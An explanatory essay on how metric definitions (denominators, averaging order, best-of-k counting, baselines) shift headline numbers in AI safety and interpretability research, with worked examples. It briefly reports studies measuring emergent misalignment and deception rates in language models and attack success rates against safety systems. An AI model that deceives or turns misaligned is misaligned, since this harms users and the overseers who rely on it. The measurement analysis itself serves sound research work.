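# How Small Definitional Choices in Metrics Change Headline Numbers in AI Safety Research

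## What a metric's definition fixes

AI safety researchers usually report a measurement as one figure, such as the share of harmful requests a model carried out or the share of tasks an agent finished. A metric is the rule that reduces many separate observations to that figure. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three such rules to the same 10,276 reasoning traces, the written working that a language model produces before it answers. In every trace, the model had switched to a wrong answer suggested by a planted hint, and the "faithfulness" rate was the share of traces in which the model acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases gave a rate of 74.4%, the same search backed by a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and a single stricter language model gave 69.7%.

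Any of these could have become the headline number, the one other people quote, with no change in what the models did.

### The decisions behind a score

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides an evaluation into three operations: selecting the items, scoring each one, and aggregating the scores. A finer breakdown helps explain why two numbers disagree. Almost any score depends on the answers to six questions.

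- Which cases get in? Studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, discard incoherent answers. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) sets the cut-off at 30 on a 100-point coherence scale, while *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses 50 for most tests and 99 for one variant.
- What counts as success? Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found a cybersecurity model that scored 0.3% when its output had to match the right answer exactly and 80.0% when the output only had to begin with it.
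- What goes in the denominator, the set of cases that divides the count? On another test in the same audit, the model Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, which makes 100.0% of readable answers or 0.2% of questions.
- Over which axis do the averages run, and in what order? *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) documents two formulas for one common accuracy measure, which average before or after combining its two ingredients and can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
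- How do repeated attempts combine? In *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), GPT-5 scores 0.99 if one of three runs has to pass and 0.54 if all three do.
- What counts as zero? Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, express a rise in bad behaviour as a share of the room above the model's starting rate, so that going from 60% to 80% scores 0.5 and going from 0% to 20% scores 0.2.

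One published number can depend on nearly all of these choices. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, from deception to dangerous content. Two judge models rate each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for behaviour. The benchmark excludes answers that score 50 or lower for coherence, and counts the remaining answers as misaligned if they score below 30 for behaviour.

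Refusals stay in the denominator for dangerous content, where refusing is the good outcome, but are excluded for hallucination, where a refusal leaves nothing to check against the facts. If 100 coherent answers include 20 misaligned ones and 30 refusals, the rate is 20% under the dangerous-content rule and about 29% under the hallucination rule. Within each behaviour, every item has equal weight (a micro average), because small subsets would otherwise have too much influence. Across the eight behaviours, each behaviour has equal weight regardless of how many items it has (a macro average).

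The last step rescales the result against the model's rate before training, so a quick reader can mistake it for the raw change. Domingues and colleagues report that models showed deception at rates of 0.46 to 0.70 before training, so Gemma-4-31B's deception shift of 0.425 probably corresponds to a raw rise of 13 to 23 percentage points, rather than 42. They warn about this and also publish the raw differences.

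A filter's position in the formula matters as well as its cut-off. Domingues and colleagues divide by coherent answers only. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also counts only coherent answers as misaligned, but divides by all answers. One experiment in that paper pushed a model toward misalignment by adding a signal to its internal activations. Above a certain strength, the signal made the model produce gibberish, and the misalignment rate fell only because few coherent answers remained. In the paper's comparisons of fine-tuned models, every answer was coherent, so the two formulas give the same number. Two papers' definitions can therefore differ without affecting their results until someone tests a model that gives incoherent answers.

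### Estimand and estimate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from statistics that make most questions about a metric's definition easier to think about. The estimand is the underlying quantity researchers want to measure, and the estimate is the number they compute from their sample.

Their example is a hypothetical drug trial. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% on standard care. Those percentages are estimates, and the estimands are the three-year survival rates across everyone whom doctors might treat. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on standard care, the shorter follow-up would have favored the new treatment whether or not it works, because survival can only fall with time. Enrolling another ten thousand patients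 would make both estimates more precise, but the comparison would still be invalid because the two rates cover different periods.

No competent medical trial would do this, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it happens regularly with attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which the tested system's response was counted as a win for the attacker.

Weighting raises the same issue in a milder form. SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on 500 software problems from 12 code repositories, which contribute very unequal numbers of problems. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examines two of its top entries, which solved 79.2% and 78.8% of the problems. Weighting every repository equally changes their scores to 76.8% and 78.0%, reversing their order. Both pairs of figures are correct, and a buyer might reasonably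 want either the success rate on this particular set of problems or the average across repositories.

### Noise, bugs and validity

The same example shows how easy it is to blame a definition for the effects of sampling noise. Sampling noise is the difference between an estimate and its estimand, and more data reduces it, whereas a new definition changes the estimand. Huang's 95% intervals for the two reweighted scores are 69.0% to 83.3% and 69.4% to 84.6%, so the data don't show which agent is really ahead under equal weighting. Among the 45 pairings of the top ten entries, Huang found 39 too close or too imprecise to call, given a two-point margin, and only one where the change of weighting was the main obstacle to ranking the pair.

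A bug differs from a definitional choice because the code fails to compute the metric its owners intended. Berriche and colleagues traced a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 to a setting that limited answers to five tokens (word fragments), below the provider's minimum of 16. Every request failed, and the 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the answer key. With the limit raised, the model scored 81.4%.

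A metric can be precisely defined and still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example that defines unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A program can apply this definition without error, and a big enough sample will remove the noise, but the result has nothing to do with safety. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) usefully distinguishes whether a procedure implements a definition from whether the definition captures the concept.

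*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study meant to count false assertions by cooperating AI agents. The judge counted any statement that contradicted the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. These miscounts were correlated with the treatment under study, so they biased the comparison rather than just adding noise. Using better judges didn't help, since three capable models made the same error under the same scoring method.

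*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) gives the usual textbook division, in which random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. A difference in definition doesn't fit neatly into either category, because two metrics can both be reliable, and each valid for its own estimand, and still produce results twenty points apart.

Some differences between a paper and its code are easy to classify as a definitional choice or a bug, but others are not. The paper for the cybersecurity benchmark CyberMetric specifies random sampling of answers, while its released script effectively takes the model's most likely word each time. For one model, the gap is 40 points. Nothing in the release shows whether the script has a bug or the paper is out of date. Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of 72 settings from documentation alone, and when nobody has written a definition down,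 it is hard to say that the code violates it.

Gemma-4's 100.0% has another problem. Accuracy among readable answers is a sensible metric to report when a model garbles three answers in a thousand, but when it garbles 998, the same formula no longer measures skill at the task. The metric can therefore stop being valid even though the code hasn't changed.

The right way to calculate a failure rate sometimes depends on what the rate is for. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a model acting as a judge received 1,000 requests and returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Counting refusals as malformed gives a failure rate of 41.7%. Excluding them from both the failures and the total gives 22.4%, which the paper treats as the true rate. That seems right for measuring whether the model can follow a format, but 41.7% is the relevant figure for someone who needs a usable verdict from each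 request.

### Common and differential shifts

When a change of definition moves every score, its effect on the ranking depends on how evenly it moves them. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) separates a common effect, the average shift across all systems, from a differential effect, the variance of the shift between systems. The common effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so only the differential effect can change the ranking. Two systems change places when the trailing one gains more on the leader than the leader's original margin.

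In one study, researchers measured how well 27 representations of speech, most of them from neural networks, preserve the acoustic layout of vowels. Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the score by 0.077 on average, but the six weakest representations gained 0.123 and the six strongest 0.028. A strong trained model still scored higher than its untrained counterparts, but its lead shrank by almost a third, from 0.317 to 0.224.

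The choice of denominator is especially likely to distort a headline number, because leaving out a system's bad answers can raise its score. One cybersecurity task excluded unreadable answers from its total. When Berriche and colleagues counted those answers and gave them the worst possible score, one of the ten models was unaffected, while the other nine lost a median of 55.9 points and up to 85.4.

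A change in scoring that shifts all systems equally can still mislead, because it preserves their order only if every system is scored by the same rule. Suppose a new rule adds eight points to every score. The ranking within a single paper stays the same. But if one paper scores model A by the old rule and another scores model B by the new one, only B gains the eight points, and a reader comparing the two abstracts would mistake those points for progress.

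A fixed pass mark makes a result sensitive to the metric's definition in the same way, even when only one system is tested. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports 100 replays of a ranking task, with a pass mark of 99% exact agreement set in advance. Exact agreement was 78%. Agreement on the top item alone was 95%, and pairwise agreement was 98.6%, 0.4 percentage points below the pass mark.

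### Why the choices go unnoticed

A metric can keep its name when its definition changes. "Macro F1", an accuracy measure, has two formulas, which can give classifiers different scores and even different rankings. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls the less familiar version a doppelganger and lists published papers that use it. Similarly, most studies of emergent misalignment inherit one scoring convention, so their rates look interchangeable even when their cut-offs differ.

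The details that distinguish one definition of a metric from another tend to be in code or an appendix. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* counts an answer with a coherence score of exactly 50 as coherent, while *Conditional misalignment* excludes it, a difference of one character in the code. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) re-scored identical outputs in *Position*, they got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score equal to the threshold counted. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the computation out of the code they release.

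Khaous and Wisniewski probably best explain why careful people overlook definitional choices. Researchers report a choice when they recognise it as arbitrary, but when they have good though not decisive reasons for it, they mistake it for a fact about the data. Khaous and Wisniewski point to brain imaging, where a survey of 241 studies found almost as many analysis pipelines as studies, and where seventy teams testing the same nine hypotheses on one dataset each used a different workflow and reported different results. Abstracts also seldom have room for a percentage's denominator, so people who copy the number usually omit the footnote that explains it.

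### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use arithmetic to prove that two formulas disagree and to set a limit on the difference, such as 0.5 for macro F1. To find out whether real data come near that limit, they have to recompute the score from stored outputs. Because the outputs stay fixed, the whole difference comes from the formula, which makes this the cleanest evidence available. But recomputing works only for choices made after the model has answered, and only if the researchers kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

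Controlled reruns can test earlier choices, such as the wording of a prompt or the number of attempts, but they reintroduce random variation. When an evaluator reanalyses its own results, or a developer's footnote gives a score under a second rule, the evidence concerns a number that people relied on. But these disclosures are voluntary, so they are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs. Audits of papers and software are a better guide. An audit can count how many definitions share a name, but it can't show how many published results would have been different unless it also recomputes the scores.

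## What the arithmetic alone can change

Arithmetic can often show exactly when two formulas will give different results. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented, except where they come from a named paper, and are small enough to check by hand.

### Dividing before or after averaging

Many interpretability results depend on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a language model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes for each token) as combinations of a few active features. Researchers measure how much this loses by rebuilding the activations from the features and comparing them with the originals.

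A common score for this is explained variance. Call the squared error on a token e, and the squared distance between that token's original activation and the average activation d. The ratio e/d is the share of the variation that the autoencoder missed, and explained variance is one minus that share. With more than one token, there are two ways to get a single share:

- The ratio of means adds up all the errors, adds up all the distances, and divides once.
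- The mean of ratios divides within each token and then averages the results.

Take two tokens from a long text, where the average activation comes from the whole text.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Explained variance, ratio of means | Explained variance, mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from average | 2 | 98 | | |
| Autoencoder A, squared error | 1 | 5 | 94% | 72% |
| Autoencoder B, squared error | 0.2 | 9.8 | 90% | 90% |

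Autoencoder A misses 6 of 100 units of variation in total, so it scores 94%. Token by token, it misses half of the variation on token 1 and about 5% on token 2, an average of 28%, so it scores 72%. Autoencoder B misses a tenth of the variation on each token and scores 90% either way. A therefore scores 4 points higher than B under the first formula and 18 points lower under the second.

The reason becomes clear if you rewrite the ratio of means:

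Σe / Σd = Σ (d / Σd) × (e / d)

This is also an average of the per-token ratios, but it weights each token by its distance from the average activation, so token 2 gets 98% of the weight instead of half. *Towards a new crown indicator* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2010) derives the same identity for citation statistics. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) derives it for a simplified form of BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts matching word sequences.

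The ratio of means minus the mean of ratios equals the covariance between e/d and d, divided by the average d. If an autoencoder's relative error is uncorrelated with a token's distance from the average, the two formulas agree. If its relative error tends to be higher on tokens near the average, as A's is, the ratio of means is lower and makes the autoencoder look better.

A single token can also badly distort the mean of ratios. If we add a third token with a squared distance of 0.01, on which A has a squared error of 0.5, A's score under the ratio of means falls from 94% to 93.5%. Under the mean of ratios, its score becomes minus 1,585%, because A's squared error on that token is 50 times the squared distance. The ratio of means can also go negative. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that the missed share exceeds 1 whenever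 the total error is larger than the total variance, but a single token can cause this only if its own error is very large.

Which order is right depends on the question. Waltman and colleagues imagine two research groups that split their papers equally between two subfields. A typical paper gets 10 citations in the first subfield and 20 in the second. Divided by those norms, group A's citation rates are 1.0 and 2.0, and group B's are 2.2 and 1.2. The ratio of means puts A ahead, 1.67 to 1.53, while the mean of ratios puts B ahead, 1.70 to 1.50. They then divide all actual and expected citation counts in the second subfield by four. Neither group's relative performance changes, but the ratio of means now puts B ahead, 1.87 to 1.33.

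That is a strong argument for the mean of ratios when the purpose is to cancel differences between fields. But the same paper rejects the idea that the mean of ratios is always right. Income per head for the European Union is total income divided by total population, and an unweighted average of national figures would make little sense. Explained variance seems closer to the income case, since its name refers to the variance of a dataset.

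"Explained variance" remains ambiguous even once the averaging order is settled. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the variance of the errors in the numerator, where the CLIP paper puts the mean squared error. The variance ignores any constant offset in the errors. Suppose the activations are single numbers, −1 and 1, and an autoencoder returns 0 and 2. Both outputs are too high by 1, so the variance of the errors is zero and the score is 100%. The mean squared error is 1, the same as the variance of the data, so the CLIP paper's formula gives 0%. Autoencoders usually include a trainable constant that should remove such an offset, so the gap is probably small in practice.

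### Weighting items or categories

Suppose a safety test has 900 common requests and 100 rare ones, and a model handles 90% of the common requests correctly but only 50% of the rare ones. Its micro average, which weights every request equally, is 86% (860 of 1,000). Its macro average, which weights the two categories equally, is 70%. A second model that handles 80% of each category correctly scores 80% on both averages, so the choice of average determines which model ranks higher.

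As before, the choice is between a ratio of means (the micro average) and a mean of ratios (the macro average). If the common category has weight w, the first model scores 50% + 40% × w, so it beats the rival's 80% only when w is above 75%. The weight is 90% in the micro average and 50% in the macro average. If the test had contained 700 common requests and 300 rare ones, the rival would have scored higher on both averages.

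*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* describes a 2017 contest to classify the sentiment of tweets. The organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall, which is the share of tweets labelled correctly in each class, averaged across the classes. The system in fifth place had the highest accuracy of the top eight, 66.4%, against 65.1% and 65.8% for the joint winners. The paper also proves that accuracy and macro recall are identical once you rescale the classes to equal size, so the two rankings differ only because the classes in the test set were unequal in size.

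The two formulas for macro F1 are more complicated, because each combines two rates. Precision and recall both start from the number of items that a classifier correctly assigned to a class. Precision divides this by the number of items it put in the class, and recall divides it by the number that really belong there. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

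The harmonic mean is low if either rate is low, so a classifier can't get a good F1 by putting everything in one class. To cover several classes, you can do either of two things:

- Compute F1 for each class, then average the F1 scores.
- Average precision over the classes, average recall over the classes, then take one harmonic mean of the two averages.

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* proves that averaging precision and recall across classes before computing F1 never gives a lower score than averaging the per-class F1 scores. The two formulas agree only when precision equals recall in every class. The gap between them is at most 0.5 for an even number of classes and 0.5 − 1/(2n²) for an odd number n, or about 0.44 for three classes.

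The paper's example comes very close to the limit. A classifier sorts 10,200 items, of which 100 belong to class A and 10,100 to class B. It labels all 100 members of A correctly but also labels 10,000 members of B as A. Class A then has a precision of 1% and a recall of 100%, and class B has the reverse. Each class has an F1 of about 0.02, so the average F1 is 0.02. But average precision and average recall are both 50.5%, so the other formula gives 0.505 to a classifier that is right 2% of the time. If the 10,000 errors were split evenly between the two directions, both formulas would give 0.02.

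*Macro F1 and Macro F1* recommends averaging the F1 scores, because the alternative rewards lopsided errors. That seems right for most purposes. In one of its examples, the two methods rank a pair of classifiers in opposite orders. One classifier scores 0.49 by averaged F1 and 0.50 by the alternative, while a more biased one scores 0.48 and 0.55. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* quotes a team in a 2023 contest that trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers computed macro F1 the other way.

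### Choosing the denominator

The same count can produce very different rates depending on the denominator, as precision and recall do. Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 questions. Model P gets 900 right and 80 wrong, and skips 20. Model Q gets 600 right and 160 wrong, and skips 240.

P answered 8% of all questions wrongly, and Q answered 16% wrongly. Of the questions each model attempted, P got 8.2% wrong and Q got 21.1% wrong. But of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, P gave a wrong answer to 80 out of 100 (80%) and Q to 160 out of 400 (40%). Someone could reasonably describe P as half as error-prone as Q, or as twice as likely as Q to give a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

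A simple identity connects the two descriptions:

errors / all questions = (share not answered correctly) × (errors / questions not answered correctly)

The share of all questions answered wrongly is 10% × 80% = 8% for P and 40% × 40% = 16% for Q. P rarely lacks the right answer but usually gives a wrong one when it does. Q lacks the right answer four times as often but skips 60% of those questions. A user who wants to know how often an answer will mislead them needs one of the first two rates, while a researcher studying whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the right answer needs the 80% and 40%.

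The rate for ignorance can get worse when a model improves. Suppose P learns the right answers to the 20 questions it used to skip, so it now gets 920 right and 80 wrong. Its errors are still 8% of all questions, but they have risen from 80% to 100% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, which is the worst possible score. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* treats avoiding this as a basic property called monotonicity, which means that a correct answer never lowers a score and an error never raises it. Several established metrics lack this property, including a version of F1 that weights each class by its size.

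When each model's behaviour sets its own denominator, a model that is more accurate on every kind of question can still score lower overall. Suppose model T attempts 100 easy questions and 300 hard ones, and gets 90% and 30% of them right. Model U attempts 300 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and gets 80% and 20% right. T is correct on 180 of its 400 attempted questions, or 45%, and U on 260 of 400, or 65%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. BLEU can show the same effect, because the weights in Cavalin and colleagues' derivation are the lengths of each system's own translations.

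### Counting repeated attempts

A best-of-k rate counts a goal as achieved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that one outcome doesn't affect the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one success is

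1 − (1 − p)^k

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to p = 0.01 and k = 392, the number of responses per goal in one published attack study. Since 0.99^392 is about 0.02, an attack that succeeds on 1% of single attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

That formula covers one goal. A headline number averages over many goals, and this is where two systems with the same one-attempt rate can come apart. Call one system Even and the other Patchy:

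- Even succeeds with probability 20% on every goal. Its best-of-49 rate is 1 − 0.8^49, or 99.998%.
- Patchy always succeeds on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest. Its best-of-49 rate is 20%, and more attempts will never raise it.

These are the two extremes. For any system with an average one-attempt rate of m, the best-of-k rate must lie between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. It can't be lower than m because extra attempts never remove a success. It reaches the upper limit when every goal has the same chance of success on each attempt, and can't exceed it because each extra attempt on a goal adds less than the one before. If we know only that a system succeeds 20% of the time on one attempt, its best-of-49 rate could therefore be anywhere from 20% to almost 100%. Putting 20% into the formula gives the top of that range, which is correct only for Even.

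The ranking can reverse with only two attempts. If Patchy always succeeds on 30% of the goals, it beats Even by 30% to 20% on one attempt. If one success in two attempts counts, Even reaches 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and takes the lead. If both attempts must succeed, Even's rate drops to 4%, while Patchy's stays at 30%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this mechanism in real attacks, where making sampling more random left the one-attempt rate mostly flat but spread successes over more goals.

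Capability researchers call best-of-k pass@k, and the same arithmetic lies behind a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, describes how this training can raise the one-attempt rate and lower the rate over many attempts. For example, a hypothetical model solves half of its problems 60% of the time and the other half 2% of the time before training. Its one-attempt rate is 31%, and its best-of-256 rate is 99.7%. After training, it always solves the first half and never the second, so both rates are 50%. Its score has risen by 19 points at k = 1 and fallen by almost 50 at k = 256.

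Whether the lost half matters is open to interpretation. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) argues that a high rate at large k can reflect luck. One of its test sets has only 30 possible answers, so guessing uniformly at random would find the right one within 100 tries 97% of the time. Zhou would presumably reply that rare correct solutions are still valuable to anyone who can easily check the answers. Both points seem right, but they apply to different uses. One lucky success may be all an attacker needs against a safety system, so the best-of-k rate is harder to dismiss there.

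Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting coverage instead, the share of problems that a model solves at least a given fraction of the time. At any threshold up to 20%, Even covers every goal, and above that it covers none. Patchy, in its original form, covers a fifth of the goals at every threshold above zero. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of coverage over all thresholds, where threshold t has weight k(1 − t)^(k−1). At k = 1 the weights are equal. As k grows, more of the weight falls on thresholds near zero, so pass@k gets closer to the share of problems that a model can solve at all, however rarely.

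Researchers have to estimate p from a finite number of attempts, which adds another choice of formula. Suppose 2 out of 10 attempts succeed and you want a best-of-5 rate. Putting p = 0.2 into the formula gives 67%. The standard estimator instead calculates the share of all possible groups of five attempts, drawn from the ten, that contain a success. Of the 252 such groups, 56 contain no success, so the estimate is 78%. The first method is too low on average because underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it.

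The standard estimator still assumes independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title as the one by Dragoi and colleagues, warns against applying it to the results of different test cases for a single program. Suppose a program passes 8 of its 10 tests. Only two tests fail, so every group of five includes a pass, and the estimator gives a pass@5 of 100% for a program that doesn't work.

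### Moving the zero point

A normalisation baseline is the reference value that counts as zero on a rescaled score. Sparse autoencoders again provide the standard example. Besides measuring the error in the activations, researchers can put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and see how much worse it predicts the next token. Loss measures how bad the predictions are, so lower is better. "Loss recovered" places the result on a scale from the damage done by some crude replacement (0%) to no damage at all (100%):

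loss recovered = (baseline loss − modified loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the modified loss is 3.3. If the crude replacement gives a loss of 12, loss recovered is 8.7/9, or 96.7%. If it gives a loss of 7, loss recovered is 3.7/4, or 92.5%. The autoencoder raises the loss by 0.3 in both cases, but that is 3.3% of the gap between the original loss and 12, and 7.5% of the gap between the original loss and 7.

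The most common crude replacement sets every activation to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), *SAEBench* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) all use it. They write the formula in three different ways, but the versions are algebraically equivalent and give the same score. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object to this baseline because zeroing activations in the model's main pathway causes such a high loss that even a very poor reconstruction gets a high score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, discuss the average activation as a more principled replacement. It keeps the model closer to its normal operation, so it will usually give a lower baseline loss and a stricter score.

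For autoencoders tested on the same part of the same language model, the choice of baseline can't change the ranking, but it can change the gap between scores. A worse autoencoder with a modified loss of 3.6 scores 93.3% with the baseline of 12 and 85% with the baseline of 7, which is 3.3 points below the better one in the first case and 7.5 in the second. But if one paper uses the baseline of 12 and another uses 7, the worse autoencoder can score higher, at 93.3% compared with 92.5% for the better one.

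Comparisons between language models are less reliable, because the baseline loss differs from model to model. Suppose a second language model also has an original loss of 3.0, and its autoencoder raises the loss to 3.4. Setting activations to zero gives this model a loss of 18, and using the average activation gives 7. Its autoencoder scores 97.3% with the zero baseline, above the first model's 96.7%, but 90% with the average-activation baseline, below the first model's 92.5%. The second autoencoder raises the loss more than the first does, and it leads under the zero baseline only because setting activations to zero also raises its language model's loss more.

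Correcting a test score for guessing also changes the headline number. With four options per question, chance is 25%, so an accuracy of 55% becomes (55 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 40%. With two options, chance is 50%, so an accuracy of 60% becomes 20%.

Some choices change the experiment even though they look like a change of baseline. Researchers who claim to have found a circuit, a small part of a model that performs one task, test it by replacing the activations everywhere else. Miller and colleagues describe a score that divides the remaining model's preference for the right answer by the full model's preference. A score of zero always means no preference. Changing the replacement value changes the remaining model's behavior and therefore the numerator, so researchers can't calculate the new score from the old one without running the model again.

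### When the order survives

Changing a metric's definition cannot change how systems rank if the new score is a strictly increasing function of the old one and the function is the same for every system. Loss recovered on a single language model meets this condition, whichever baseline the researchers choose.

But an increasing function is only guaranteed to preserve the order of systems if it is applied to the final score. Best-of-k applies one to each goal's success rate and then averages the results, which can change the order, as it did when Even overtook Patchy. If all goals were equally hard for each system, best-of-k would be an increasing function of the one-attempt rate and the order would hold.

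If one system does at least as well as another on every item, changing the weights can't put it behind, provided both systems get the same weights. This applies to micro and macro averages on a fixed test, and to both versions of explained variance, because the distances from the average activation depend on the data and not on the autoencoder. If each system wins on some items, putting enough weight on the items either one wins will put it ahead. The ranking of autoencoders A and B could reverse because A did better on token 2 and B did better on token 1. Even a system that does at least as well on every item can fall behind if the weights differ between systems, as they can for models T and U, where each model's weights depended on which questions it attempted.

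For repeated attempts, Dragoi and colleagues prove that if A's coverage is at least as high as B's at every threshold, then A's pass@k is at least as high for every k. A needs at least as many problems as B above every level of reliability, but it doesn't have to beat B on each problem. The reverse doesn't hold, because a system can lead at every k greater than one while solving fewer problems reliably.

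All of these guarantees depend on scoring every system by the same rule. A reader comparing two papers that use different rules needs enough information to convert one score into the other. The original and baseline losses are enough for loss recovered, but best-of-k requires the results for each goal.

Typical gaps can be far below the theoretical limit. In simulations with mildly uneven classes, *Macro F1 and Macro F1* found that its two formulas differed by up to about 2 percentage points. With a 95-to-5 split and classifiers that guessed at random, the typical gap was 0.13. Only measurements on real activations can show whether the covariance that separates the two versions of explained variance is large or close to zero.

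Across 492 translation systems, Cavalin and colleagues found an average BLEU of 0.29 when they pooled the counts and 0.39 when they averaged sentence scores. The correlation between the two was only 0.48. They attribute the gap to the order of averaging. But they also computed pooled BLEU on 1,000 random resamples of each test set and averaged the results, which should be close to the ordinary pooled score. The correlation between those two scores was only 0.53, so something other than the order of averaging may account for part of the gap.

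## Interpretability scores recomputed under different formulas

One researcher had to withdraw a result after mixing two versions of explained variance in a comparison, and then measured how much the two versions differ on real activations.

The scores were for sparse autoencoders, which turn an activation vector of perhaps 512 numbers into thousands of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Each feature has a fixed direction, and the autoencoder rebuilds the vector by multiplying each active feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role. They usually report L0, the average number of features active per token, and fidelity, how closely the rebuilt vectors match the originals. An autoencoder with more active features can generally rebuild vectors more closely,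 so a fidelity score is hard to interpret without the L0.

### Three formulas with one name

Papers often give fidelity as the "fraction of variance unexplained", which is one minus explained variance. Stefan Heimersheim, who was working on interpretability at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned other researchers in a forum post that people compute this fraction in three ways:

- The pooled version is the ratio of means, which divides total squared error by total variance.
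- The per-token version is the mean of ratios, which divides within each token first.
- The per-dimension version computes a separate ratio for each component of the vector, using all the tokens, and then averages over the components.

He found the per-token version in SAEBench and in SAELens, a software library for training and testing autoencoders.

The per-dimension version weights all dimensions equally, even those that vary little. Suppose a vector has two dimensions, with variances of 99 and 1, and an autoencoder leaves squared errors of 0.99 and 0.5 on them. The pooled version divides the total error of 1.49 by the total variance of 100 and subtracts the result from 1, which gives a score of 98.5%. The per-dimension version averages the separate scores of 99% and 50%, which gives 74.5%.

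The per-dimension version also depends on the choice of axes. If the two components and their errors are uncorrelated, rotating the space by 45 degrees gives each new component a variance of 50 and a squared error of 0.745. The per-dimension score rises to 98.5%, although the autoencoder reconstructs exactly the same points. The other two versions use only distances, which rotation doesn't change. That seems a good reason to avoid the per-dimension version unless the individual components mean something.

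A researcher who computes explained variance with a ready-made function may get a uniform average over outputs. In scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, *sklearn.metrics.explained_variance_score* averages this way unless the user changes a setting. Lightning AI's *Explained Variance* documents a similar default for PyTorch, the software in which many researchers build neural networks.

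The scikit-learn function also needs a rule for components that never vary, because dividing by their zero variance gives no finite value. By default, it scores such a component 100% if the prediction is perfect and 0% otherwise. A negligible error in a constant component can therefore lower the overall score as much as failing to explain any of the variation in a component that matters.

### A withdrawn claim about clustering

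Heimersheim asked whether high explained variance was good evidence that autoencoders had found real structure. It would not be if a much cruder method could reconstruct the activations equally well.

The crude method was K-means clustering, which sorts vectors into a fixed number of groups and replaces each vector with the average of its group. This corresponds to an autoencoder with one active feature per token. He clustered activations from two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using about 4,000 or 16,000 groups to roughly match the number of features in the autoencoders. He computed the clustering scores himself and copied the autoencoders' scores from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such results.

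Clustering, which uses one feature per token, appeared to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only autoencoders with more than 100 active features per token matched it. If one feature per token could explain as much variance as a hundred, explained variance would be poor evidence for autoencoders.

But Heimersheim had used the pooled formula for the clustering, while Neuronpedia had used the per-token formula for the autoencoders. When he scored everything with the pooled formula, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as basic autoencoders but clearly less than better ones, which often exceeded 90%. A stronger baseline, which first applied principal component analysis to capture the main directions of variation, had seemed to beat the autoencoders at most sparsity levels. With the pooled formula, it did about as well as the basic ones.

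Heimersheim kept the old text visible, labelled it "no longer true", and concluded that the corrected result was not evidence for or against autoencoders.

He had made a second mistake, which other researchers pointed out. Variance measures squared distance from the average, and his code had measured squared distance from zero. His logs give the clustering scores both ways:

| Layer | Groups | Average not subtracted | Average subtracted | Growth in the missed share |
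|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% | × 1.29 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% | × 1.29 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% | × 1.43 |
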